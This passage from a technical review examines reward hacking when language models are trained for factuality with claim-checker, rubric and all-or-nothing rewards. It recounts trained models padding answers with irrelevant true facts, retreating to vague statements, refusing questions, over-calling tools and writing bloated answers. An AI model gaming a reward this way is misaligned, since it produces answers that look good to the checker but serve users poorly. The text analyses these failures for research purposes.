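Even so, combining all three rewards worked better than the alternatives. Human evaluators rated answers from the resulting model as more complete than the starting model's in 23% of cases and less complete in 11.5%, with ties in the rest. Its answers also contained fewer factual errors.

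### FActScore's length penalty

Min and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model may get a higher FActScore by abstaining too often or by giving fewer facts. They recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score. In their results, the number of claims distinguishes Alpaca and Vicuna, two 7-billion-parameter chat models that both had a precision of about 40%. Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 46, so Vicuna gave roughly 18 supported claims to Alpaca's 7.

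The paper's definition doesn't penalise brevity, but the software does. According to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, a setting called gamma lowers the score of any response with fewer than a chosen number of claims, which is 10 by default.

Of the three answers about Mary I, this penalty would lower the score of only the short one, and the general answer would still score higher than the detailed one. The threshold is also low for a biography. Human-written biographies in Min and colleagues' comparison averaged 29 claims, so a model could make nearly two thirds fewer without a penalty.

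Min and colleagues anticipated two of the four forms of drift, refusals and fewer claims. They had less reason to worry about vagueness. They chose biographies partly because these contain specific information, and models that weren't trained on the score did generally write specific biographies. Irrelevant claims were already appearing. Human annotators judged about 15% of the claims from PerplexityAI, a search-based system, to be irrelevant, and Min and colleagues found that it often copied search results that had little to do with the prompt.

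### Preference tuning without a loss of detail

The strongest early evidence that rewarding factual precision need not reduce detail comes from Tian and colleagues, who ranked pairs of responses by truthfulness and trained on them with DPO. They tested two ways of scoring a response. The first is the share of its claims that FActScore's checker finds supported. The second, which needs no outside evidence, is a language model's average confidence in the response's claims. To measure confidence in a claim, they turn it into a question, have the model answer it 20 times, and take the share of answers that match the most common one.

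Two 7-billion-parameter Llama models were trained on biographies of well-known people and on answers to medical questions, then tested on people and illnesses not seen in training. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per response.

| Model and task | Before DPO | Ranked by checker | Ranked by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.6 / 2.9 |
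| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 17.1 / 2.0 | 11.3 / 2.1 |
| Llama 1, medical | 10.8 / 6.3 | 10.9 / 4.5 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama 2, medical | 11.8 / 6.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

When the checker ranked the pairs, errors fell in all four cases and the number of correct claims rose or stayed about the same. The biographies from Llama 1 contained 28% fewer claims overall but slightly more correct ones.

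Ranking by confidence worked less well on biographies, where Llama 1 made 23% fewer correct claims and Llama 2 made 7% fewer. The confidence score rewards claims on which the model gives the same answer every time, and these are presumably better known and more general. On the medical questions, however, the same method led Llama 1 to make more correct and more incorrect claims.

Tian and colleagues counted a medical claim as correct only if it was also relevant to the question, and they report that practically all claims in the biographies were relevant. Human evaluators, who counted facts and errors themselves, found that the accuracy of Llama 1's biographies rose from 58% to 85% after training on pairs ranked by the checker. These checks make it unlikely that the model just learned to exploit the checker's errors or to fill its answers with irrelevant facts.

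They did not test whether claims became less specific or ask a judge which answers were more useful overall. They did notice that the tuned models wrote simpler, more direct sentences and that some biographies no longer followed chronological order. GPT-4 rated the checker-trained Llama 1 model as less conversational than its predecessor on 77.5% of 40 questions. A reader might not mind these changes, but they show that training on the pairs affected the models' style as well as their factual accuracy.

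The gain was also smaller for a model that had already had ordinary chat training. Tuning Llama-2-Chat on checker-ranked pairs cut errors in biographies from 6.4 to 4.1 and slightly raised the number of correct claims. On medical questions, correct claims fell only from 9.6 to 9.4 and errors only from 5.5 to 5.3.

### How preference pairs can teach brevity

Suppose a model writes ten biographies of one person, each with the same eight correct claims but a different number of errors, from zero to nine. In each of the 45 possible pairs, the more precise biography has fewer claims and is normally shorter. These pairs would give DPO a perfectly consistent signal in favour of shorter answers, although the shorter answers in this example leave out only errors.

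A preference pair does not identify which claims are false. Training moves the model towards whatever separates preferred texts from rejected ones across many pairs. Learning that one politician attended a different school helps only with that politician, whereas stopping earlier lowers the training loss on every pair whose preferred answer is shorter. Only general habits can carry over to people the model has not seen in training. Some of these habits are useful, such as leaving out the kinds of detail the model often gets wrong. Others, such as ending every biography after a few sentences, also remove correct claims.

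Real answers also differ in how many correct claims they contain, and precision ignores this. The three answers about Queen Mary I would give two pairs that are not ties. The detailed answer would be rejected in both, once for a shorter answer and once for a vaguer one.

Converting precision scores into preference pairs can favour brevity even when short and long answers are equally precise on average. Suppose one answer makes two claims, another makes ten, and every claim has an independent 90% chance of being correct. Expected precision is 0.9 for both, but the short answer is free of errors 81% of the time and the long one only 35% of the time. The short answer scores higher in 53% of comparisons, the long answer scores higher in 19%, and the rest are ties. With ties discarded, the short answer is preferred in 74% of pairs. The short answer tends to lose by a wide margin, because a single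 error halves its precision, but preference pairs do not record the margin.

This effect depends on how accurate the model is. If each claim has a 70% chance of being correct, the short answer wins only 53% of the pairs that are not ties, and with a 57% chance it wins 49%. Llama 1's biographies were 57% precise before Tian and colleagues tuned it, so this effect would not have pushed it towards short answers. That may be one reason the model kept its correct claims. It also makes their result less reassuring for newer models, whose claims are more often correct and whose pairs would therefore favour short answers more strongly.

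Chen and colleagues later used pairs of similar length. This removes the most obvious cue, length, but not the incentive to be vague, because a vague answer such as "in the 1550s" can be as long as a precise one such as "in July 1553".

FLAME and FactAlign, two 2024 methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained in 2026, are not equally susceptible to this problem. FLAME builds its pairs the same way Tian and colleagues do, so the same reasoning applies to it.

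FactAlign labels whole responses by F1@100, which gives full recall only to answers with at least 100 supported claims, far more than a typical answer contains. An answer with 20 claims, all supported, scores 0.33, while one with 45 claims, 30 of them supported, scores 0.41. Adding a claim to the first answer would raise its expected score if the claim had more than about a one-in-six chance of being right. Taken alone, these labels favour long answers, even those with many mistakes.

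FactAlign's sentence labels counteract this, because a sentence is labelled good only if every claim in it is supported. If each claim has a 90% chance of passing, a sentence with one claim is labelled good 90% of the time, but a sentence with four claims only 66% of the time. Together, the two kinds of label favour many short sentences with one safe claim each. Those claims could be accurate details if the model knows enough about the subject, or filler if it doesn't.

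## 2025: training against a claim checker, and the turn to general statements

In online reinforcement learning, any behavior that raises the score can grow stronger at every step. In 2025, two groups reported training models online with VeriScore as the reward. The models learned to give shorter answers, and also to make general statements that were true but told the reader little.

### A reward with three terms

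Chen and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Washington, released *Learning to Reason for Factuality* in August 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it for 2026. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to write its reasoning before answering. The checker scored only the answer. A larger model, Llama 4, wrote the 7,000 training questions, many of which ask for explanations, such as how anti-reflective coatings work or why some materials conduct electricity better than others.

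The full reward is

S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · [1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0]

The first term is smoothed precision. The second rewards detail, but its logarithm makes each additional supported claim add less than the one before. The third is meant to keep answers relevant. For this term, the original Llama model writes its own answer to the question and then judges which of the two is better. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance, and if both are zero, only precision counts. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

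Chen and colleagues explain the need for the relevance term with an answer from their early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were "not readily available", and offered to talk about immigration law instead. A large number of correct facts about immigration law followed. (Wildes is best known for defending John Lennon against deportation.)

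This answer makes one claim about Wildes. VeriScore probably skips the disclaimer, which contains nothing to verify, and a web search can easily confirm the facts about immigration law. Precision and detail level are therefore both high, and F1@K would be high too. If the model knew nothing else about Wildes, the first sentence and the disclaimer would have made a good answer without the filler that follows.

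### What each term changed

To see what the terms do, Chen and colleagues trained the model with several combinations of them and tested it on six sets of prompts, including the FActScore biographies. They scored the test answers with different models from those used in training. VeriScore's extractor and verifier counted the claims, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's. The table gives averages over the six sets.

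| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, small detail term (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance, small detail term | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
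| Precision, relevance, large detail term (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained only for factuality learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. The precision-only run in the table did not do this. Its total claims fell by 12%, from 45.6 to 40.1, because it made fewer than half as many unsupported claims. Its supported claims, and with them the detail level, rose by 28%. GPT-4o still preferred the original model's answers more often than not.

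Brevity cannot explain this preference. The run with a small detail term and no relevance term averaged 48.8 claims per answer, more than the original model, and had the lowest win rate, while the run with precision and relevance made the fewest claims, 39.8, and had the highest. Chen and colleagues examined the answers from the run with the lowest win rate and found that general statements, correct but less relevant to the question, had inflated both its precision and its detail level.

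Adding the relevance term to the precision-only reward raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by only 1.6. Most of the gain in precision therefore did not depend on irrelevant material.

The win rates need some caution because GPT-4o may have given little weight to the removal of a dozen unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues say that even the best language models have difficulty judging the factuality of long answers. A reader who would have believed those claims might prefer the precision-only model. No human evaluators checked the claims or the preferences.

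### Why the number of supported claims rose

A precision-only reward does not count supported claims, so their increase needs an explanation. The increase is also probably larger than the table suggests. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own most precise responses, which reduced supported claims to 17.5 per answer. The runs in the table probably started from this fine-tuned model, since the results for precision and relevance are identical to those of the main model, which was fine-tuned this way. If so, precision-only training raised supported claims by about 70%.

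Smoothing slightly favours longer answers. If 75% of an answer's claims are supported, its smoothed precision is 15/21 (0.714) with 20 claims and 30/41 (0.732) with 40. Doubling the number of claims adds less than 0.02, while chance alone typically moves the precision of a 20-claim answer by about 0.10. The effect is consistent and might add up over thousands of questions, but it is a weak explanation for an increase of this size.

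If the model adds ten filler claims to the 20-claim answer, each with a 99% chance of passing, smoothed precision rises from 0.714 to 0.803, about five times the gain from doubling the length. The model can also replace five claims that each have a 50% chance of passing with five filler claims, which raises the score to 0.831 without changing the answer's length. This resembles the precision-only run, in which supported claims replaced unsupported ones and the total number of claims changed little.

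Some of the new claims may be useful facts that the model had learned but used to leave out. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model invented a founder, an exact founding date and a number of annual emergency visits. The model trained for precision and relevance dropped these and added the hospital's street address. But it also gave both the address and the founding year twice, and included the statement that Bellevue, as a major medical centre, "is equipped to handle emergency situations". The second answer is more accurate but gives less information per sentence. A relevance judge is unlikely to penalise this, because the whole answer is about the hospital.

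Results on FACTORY, a set of prompts that people selected as difficult, also suggest that the trained model turned to general statements. On the hard subset, the original model made 7.8 supported claims per answer, while the model trained for precision and relevance made 20.2. Reinforcement learning gave the model verdicts on its answers but no documents to learn from, so it probably did not learn that many new facts about obscure subjects. Its win rate on this subset was 47.1%, the lowest across the six prompt sets. On biographies, supported claims rose less, from 10.3 to 14.8, and the win rate was 59.8%.

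The weights determine whether filler still raises the reward once relevance counts. With μ at 0.1, losing the comparison with the reference answer lowers the reward by 0.1. In the 20-claim example, ten filler claims add 0.089, so they reduce the total reward if they turn a win into a loss. A small detail term raises their gain to 0.094, still just below the 0.1 penalty. A large one raises it to 0.137 (using natural logarithms), which more than offsets the penalty. The example assumes that filler decides the comparison, which will not always be true, but the win rates in the table fall in the same order, from 54.4% to 51.8% to 45.7%. Amatya and colleagues reran the method in 2026 and found that precision still dominated relevance in the full reward.

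The result for the small detail term without relevance is harder to explain. The model made about eight more supported claims per answer than in the precision-only run, but the detail term added only about 0.002 to its reward for them. An incentive that small seems unlikely to have caused the change by itself. The table gives one result for each reward and doesn't show how much repeated runs would differ, so part of the gap between these two runs may be chance.

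### Where detail was lost

Detail did fall at the fine-tuning stage, where precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9% and the number of supported claims fell by a quarter. Selection for precision is a likely cause, since Chen and colleagues didn't restrict length at this stage. It may not be the only one, because the model wrote the fine-tuning responses from a prompt with two worked examples, which could have shortened them regardless of the selection rule.

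With GPT-4o as the judge, the fine-tuned model had a win rate of 51.0%, so it lost a quarter of its supported claims without becoming less preferred. The precision-only run gained supported claims but became less preferred. For these two models, detail level alone would have been a misleading guide to preference.

Chen and colleagues also tried DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model. For each question, they considered only pairs of responses whose lengths differed by at most 10%, and took the pair with the largest gap in precision if that gap exceeded ten points. This gave 3,700 pairs.

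Detail recovered to 25.7 supported claims per answer, and precision reached 67.8%, almost as high as with online training. But the win rate fell to 37.8%. The win rate was 30.1% on the hard FACTORY prompts, where supported claims more than doubled.

Matching the lengths of preferred and rejected answers may have contributed to the turn to general statements. It leaves fewer pairs in which the preferred answer simply stops earlier, so safer wording is one of the few remaining differences that carry over between questions.

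Length-matched pairs do not always do this much damage. Chen, Asai and colleagues applied the same 10% limit when they trained Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, with DPO. The model's score fell only from 54.7 to 53.0 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers to varied instructions with a fixed set of reference answers. Factual precision also improved less, by 8.5 points on the study's two long-form test sets.

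### The same reward on other models

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B online with several baseline rewards to compare with their own all-or-nothing reward. One baseline reward was the share of claims supported under VeriScore's method, with no term for detail or relevance, so it is an independent counterpart to the precision-only run at Meta.

It cut the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%. But the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, and its score on ArenaHard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, fell from 18.7 to 14.9. On the other eight benchmarks, which cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual questions and following precise instructions, the average barely changed, from 67.8 to 67.4. The model had kept its other abilities but become worse at writing open-ended answers. The AlpacaEval score is adjusted for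 length, so shorter answers alone are unlikely to explain its drop.

These figures come from the VeriScore runs, which Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped at 1,000 steps instead of their usual 2,000 to limit the damage. By then Qwen3-8B had lost more than a fifth of its AlpacaEval score.

The smaller model lost less, going from 41.7 to 38.4 on AlpacaEval and from 12.6 to 11.7 on ArenaHard. One possible reason is the KL penalty, which limits how far training moves a model from its starting point. Chen, Asai and colleagues list a weight of 0.003 for the 4B model and 0.001 for the 8B model. If they also used these values for the VeriScore runs, the smaller model had the stronger penalty. Its precision also improved slightly less, by 19.3 points compared with 21.3.

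Chen, Asai and colleagues examined the outputs and found that models exploit the reward in two ways. They add correct but irrelevant information, as in the answer about Leon Wildes, or they replace informative details with high-level, trivially true statements. To illustrate the second, the researchers show an answer from the VeriScore-trained model that is more general than the one from their own model. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence than these examples, because the researchers do not report how often either behavior occurs and had an interest in showing that the rival reward was worse.

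They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the retrieved documents do not contradict, which they call conflict-only VeriScore. This was meant to avoid penalising true claims when the search finds no evidence for them. The model then produced correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

This may be because, to save time, they gathered up to ten web pages for each question before training and checked all claims against those pages. The pages will rarely support a claim about an unrelated subject, but they won't contradict it either. Filler therefore has to stay close to the topic to count as supported under the ordinary reward, but it can be about anything under the conflict-only reward. At Meta, the checker ran a new web search for every claim, so a true statement on any subject could count as supported. That may be why an answer about one lawyer included material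 on immigration law.

Training against a claim checker did not always increase supported claims. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, report that in their experiments at Baidu, training with rewards based on FActScore consistently increased precision but reduced recall. Chen and colleagues had warned about this drift towards saying less. The two projects used different models, questions and checkers, so it is hard to tell what determines whether a model shortens its answers or adds supported claims to them.

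Li and colleagues' own reward addresses both problems by defining recall differently. Before training, they have the starting model answer each question eight times, check all the claims against Wikipedia, and keep the supported ones, minus duplicates and unimportant items. The remaining claims form a checklist of facts the model can state. During training, recall is the share of the checklist that an answer covers. A model cannot raise its recall with facts about immigration law unless they are on the list, and leaving out a listed fact lowers its reward. A separate term scores how likely each claim is to be true, and a length penalty discourages padding.

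### When the reward counts only coverage

A reward for coverage alone causes the reverse problem. Developers often train models for open-ended tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question. For a question about a persistent cough, the criteria might include mentioning allergies and saying when to see a doctor. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, which is a form of recall.

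*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) compared medical answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after rubric-based training. Three leading language models judged the answers. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for getting facts right or leaving things out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in clinical consultation, where two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

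The same thing can happen with tool calls. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a model trained to call chemistry tools with a reward that credited the right calls but did not penalize others. The model made 18.3 calls per question when about three were needed, and it usually reached its call limit before answering. Adding a precision term to the reward reduced this to about three calls.

Rewarding factual precision alone would not be enough for written answers, since padding can be true. In October 2026, Ryu, Kim and colleagues proposed a precision term in *Eat Your Precision* that also requires each part of an answer to be necessary. They call the resulting reward FORK.

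1. A language model divides the answer into units of about one sentence and discards greetings and headings.
2. For each criterion that the answer meets, a grader identifies the units that contribute to meeting it. Each criterion has one credit, which these units share equally, so three sentences that make the same point get a third of a credit each.
3. The grader sets a threshold for the answer, and a unit is necessary if its total credit reaches it.
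4. The grader separately judges whether each unit is factually correct. One error makes the whole unit incorrect.
5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines it with rubric recall in a weighted harmonic mean, in which a parameter β (unrelated to the KL weight) gives recall more influence when it is above 1.

The three answers about Mary I show the difference from F1@K. Suppose the rubric has five equally weighted criteria: her father, the date she became queen, her marriage to Philip, the burning of Protestants and her successor. The detailed answer meets all five, but only one of its three sentences is free of errors, so its precision is 1/3 and its reward, with β at 1, is 0.50. The short answer is one correct and necessary sentence, but it meets only one criterion, so its reward is 0.33. The general answer meets none and scores 0. The detailed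 answer, which most people would want, now scores highest, whereas F1@10 gave the general answer a perfect score.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same set of medical questions that Mahmoud and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 judged necessity and correctness directly for the precision column, and compared whole answers without a rubric for the win rate. Length is presumably in characters.

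| Reward | Rubric recall | Precision | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| FORK, necessity judged by a simple prompt | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

With coverage as the only reward, answers became almost four times as long and lost nearly every comparison with the original model's. One answer about a cough ended with "Stay well!" and the signature "Qwen", then started over several times until it was cut off mid-sentence. Padding could also introduce errors. After correctly solving a physics problem, the model added a verification step that contradicted its solution.

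FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than those from the coverage reward, and their recall was about three points lower. Setting β to 1.25 recovered those three points, and the answers were still 2.1 times shorter. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the win rate was 7.1% with the coverage reward and 74.1% with FORK. On science questions, where the coverage reward had done less harm, the win rate rose less, from 38.6% to 61.5%.

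Ryu and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring each part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct, but the win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. A long list of things to include can easily outweigh two criteria that apply to the answer as a whole. Judging each sentence worked much better, and linking necessity to the rubric raised the win rate further, from 44.0% to 68.0%. In a test on 40 answers, Ryu and colleagues could delete about 40% of the units, starting with those their method marked as unnecessary, with almost no loss of recall.

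FORK's precision term undid most of the harm that coverage training did to factual correctness, but it did not make answers more factual than the original model's. On the seven-point scale, factual correctness was 4.90 for the original model, 3.77 after coverage training and 4.81 with FORK. The term's grader judges correctness without searching for evidence for each claim, and its verdicts on necessity agreed only moderately with those of stronger models (a correlation of 0.53). The method also needs a rubric for every question, and writing one for a biography of a little-known person requires already knowing which facts matter.

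How the reward combines precision and recall also matters. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean with a simple average, precision rose from 53.2% to 55.3% and recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, because the model could offset missing content with higher precision. Meta's reward also adds its terms, so it allows the same trade-off.

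## 2025: all-or-nothing rewards and the dispute over shorter answers

A reward based on the share of supported claims gives partial credit to an answer that contains errors. In late 2025, two teams published methods that give a long answer credit for accuracy only if the checker finds no errors in it, so adding a claim can never help it pass. Both teams' models made far fewer claims after training, but the teams interpret this differently. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December), researchers at Peking University and Xiaomi call the reduction an evasive strategy and a form of reward hacking. Chen, Asai and colleagues (October) argue that their model became selective, dropping the claims it was unsure of and keeping the rest.

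### The Peking–Xiaomi reward

The Peking–Xiaomi team trained two small reasoning models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on three kinds of task. Some were short trivia and mathematics questions, and a quarter of the mathematics problems had no solution. Others were about a long web document that came with the prompt. The rest were open questions that the models had to answer from memory.

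The team made the open questions by having a language model broaden trivia questions that MiMo-7B had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. For example, "Who won the 2008 Men's Singles Final at Wimbledon?" became a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname, the King of Clay. Each trivia question came with web pages, which the model in training never saw. The checker, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, compared each answer with those pages.

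The reward for a long answer is

f_claim − 0.2 · p_format − 0.2 · p_density

Here f_claim is 1 if the checker finds support for every claim and 0 otherwise, and p_format is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. The last term penalizes low information density and is meant to discourage short answers. It is 0 for a rich and comprehensive answer, 0.5 for one that adds some relevant information, and 1 for one that answers the question but adds nothing. An error-free answer therefore earns 1, 0.9 or 0.8, depending on how much information it gives.

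A model loses only 0.2 in reward for leaving an error-free answer bare. If each claim has an independent 99% chance of passing, a detailed answer of ten claims has a higher expected reward than a bare answer of two, 0.90 against 0.78. At 97% the two are about equal, at 0.74. At 90% the bare answer is well ahead, at 0.61 against 0.35. The penalty can therefore make a model more detailed only on subjects where almost all its claims would pass.

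An answer can also pass without making any factual claims. The checker labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of evidence, and the last label covers greetings, opinions and disclaimers. An answer passes if every sentence is either supported or not in need of evidence. A reply containing only a disclaimer, such as "I have no reliable information about this person", should therefore pass, and would earn 0.8 even with the full density penalty.

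Short questions use a different scale, on which a correct answer earns 1, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and an answer in the wrong format −0.2. Refusing a short question therefore has the higher expected reward only if the model has less than a 10% chance of being right. On an open question, if refusals do earn 0.8, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever even a rich answer has less than an 80% chance of being free of errors. The team attributes the refusals it saw on long questions to caution carried over from the short ones, but the reward for long answers may have encouraged refusals directly.

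### More accurate answers with fewer claims

The team tested the models on three benchmarks: FACTS Grounding, which has questions about a supplied document; the FActScore prompts, which are requests for biographies; and LongFact, which has prompts for long answers on many subjects. For each benchmark, the table gives the share of answers without an error, the share of supported claims, and the average number of claims per answer. In one version of the training, the checker read only the final answer. In another, the model also had to submit a summary of its reasoning for checking.

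| Benchmark and measure | MiMo-7B, before | MiMo-7B, answer only | MiMo-7B, with summary | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, answer only | Qwen3-4B, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, error-free answers | 35.0% | 82.3% | 79.4% | 47.1% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| FACTS Grounding, supported claims | 85.2% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 83.6% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| FACTS Grounding, claims per answer | 14.2 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
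| FActScore, error-free answers | 1.0% | 21.2% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 44.0% | 44.2% |
| FActScore, supported claims | 19.1% | 32.7% | 27.2% | 28.7% | 52.2% | 75.7% |
| FActScore, claims per answer | 19.7 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 16.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| LongFact, error-free answers | 32.0% | 43.0% | 51.5% | 38.0% | 74.7% | 73.0% |
| LongFact, supported claims | 84.7% | 90.5% | 91.2% | 89.9% | 96.2% | 97.3% |
| LongFact, claims per answer | 23.3 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 22.6 | 11.2 | 14.7 |

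In every case, both measures of accuracy rose, and the number of claims fell by between 32% and 69% despite the density penalty. The gains on FACTS Grounding may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-OSS-120B checked the answers both in training and in this test. For the other two benchmarks, the team used a different checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, on 100 prompts each.

Refusals account for much of the improvement on FActScore. The researchers read the answers and found that the trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the questions and MiMo-7B about 20%. This test counts an answer with no claims as error-free, so about 30 points of Qwen3-4B's 44% error-free answers must be refusals. The other 14 points amount to a fifth of the questions it did answer, up from a twentieth before training. For the answer-only version of MiMo-7B, only about one point of the error-free answers comes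 from actual biographies. Only 10% of the answers from the version with summaries passed, so either it refused fewer than 20% of the questions or some of its refusals also contained claims that failed.

### The case for evasion

The FACTS Grounding results are perhaps the best support for the Peking–Xiaomi team's charge of evasion. MiMo-7B's answers went from about 12 supported claims to 6 even though the document was in the prompt, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop.

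The order in which MiMo-7B learned also fits. On trivia questions, its wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps while its correct answers barely increased. The number of correct answers climbed only after the rate of wrong answers had levelled off.

Refusing also seems to have been partly a response to instructions. In a separate experiment, the team included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in half of the training prompts. When they left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model did not recognise a single unanswerable question. A model that had learned to notice the limits of its knowledge would presumably do so without the instruction.

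None of this shows that the short answers were worse. A question about a document may need only six claims, and the team does not report whether readers or a judge preferred the longer answers in the main experiment. Elsewhere, the researchers describe the same drop in claim counts more neutrally, saying that the models learned to be concise in order to stay factual.

The team tried two other ways to get more detail. One used a judge, which was told to ignore accuracy. It compared each answer with the untrained model's answer to the same question and gave a reward of 1 if the new answer was more informative. This method did not noticeably increase the number of claims. The team suspects that the judge kept rating the shorter answers higher because the long ones contained so many errors. If so, nearly every answer earned the same reward, and the model had nothing to learn from. It would also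 mean that the judge took accuracy into account despite its instructions and rated the short answers better overall, which counts in their favour.

The other remedy rewarded an answer for its number of claims, divided by the number in the untrained model's answer and capped at 1. Answers got longer late in training, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks. The team concludes that developers have to choose between concise, accurate answers and detailed ones with more errors. But the ratio counts every claim, supported or not, so a model can raise it by adding unsupported claims. The detail term that Chen and colleagues at Meta used counts only supported claims, and precision stayed at 67% even when they gave the term a large weight. The experiment is therefore better evidence about this particular ratio than about rewards for detail in general.

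### The case for selectivity

Chen, Asai and colleagues call their reward Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer for contradictions with eight retrieved passages, and its instructions state that leaving out information is not an error.

The two rewards treat claims missing from the documents in opposite ways. The Peking–Xiaomi checker has to mark such a claim as unsupported unless it can quote evidence, so an answer can lose all its credit for accuracy over one true but obscure detail. Binary RAR accepts the same detail, but it also accepts an invented one if no retrieved passage contradicts it. Binary RAR therefore puts less pressure on a model to leave out obscure facts.

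The main evidence for selectivity comes from biographies, where the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all the claims that disappeared had been unsupported, and factual precision rose from 29% to 63% by these counts.

On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B wrote shorter answers but did about as well. Its score went from 54.7 to 53.9 with the usual adjustment for length, and from 59.4 to 59.3 without it. The unadjusted score matters because the adjustment could have hidden a penalty for brevity. The same model lost 12.5 points when trained on the share of supported claims. Many AlpacaEval prompts don't depend on obscure facts, though, so a good score there is little evidence of whether a biography omits something important.

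Short questions allow a more direct test, because each has a known answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues used PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, and GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions.

| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
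|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Accuracy on questions it answered | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

These figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% of all PopQA questions and from 49% to 44% of all GPQA questions. The model mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly. On PopQA, it avoided about 18 wrong answers for each correct answer it lost. On GPQA, it avoided fewer than five, although some of the lost correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, since the test is multiple-choice. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so the model had not lost knowledge.

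This is good evidence that the models are selective in short answers. It may not apply to long answers, where a model has to assess many claims and gets one verdict for all of them. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their models also express uncertainty about particular people or facts in long answers, but give no figures for how often.

Binary RAR gives a refusal the same reward as a correct answer. *TruthRL*, by contrast, rewards correct answers, penalises false ones and treats "I don't know" as acceptable when the model is uncertain. If these outcomes were worth 1, −1 and 0, for example, the model would do best to answer whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. Binary RAR has no such threshold and relies on the KL penalty instead.

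### When the KL penalty is too weak

The KL penalty matters for long answers too. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set its weight to 0.001, the model gave very short answers that contained few errors but did worse on AlpacaEval. They call this reward hacking, so they accept that their reward can produce the behavior the Peking–Xiaomi team describes.

Yet their main run with Qwen3-8B used the same weight and kept its AlpacaEval score. Their account of the failure doesn't name the model, but it was most likely Qwen3-4B, whose main run used 0.003. If so, the same penalty was strong enough for the 8B model but too weak for the 4B model. Roit and colleagues saw something similar in summarisation, where the smallest model's summaries shrank most. A developer who adopts the reward would have to find a suitable weight for each model by trial.

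In their summary for non-specialists, Chen, Asai and colleagues write that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers", but answers did get shorter in their run at 0.001. They also report a proof that the method makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. Answers can still get much shorter, because most error-free answers on an unfamiliar subject were short before training. The proof doesn't rule out vaguer answers either, since a vaguer answer is more likely to be error-free.

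The Peking–Xiaomi team removed the KL penalty altogether. That alone might explain why its models cut more than they needed to.

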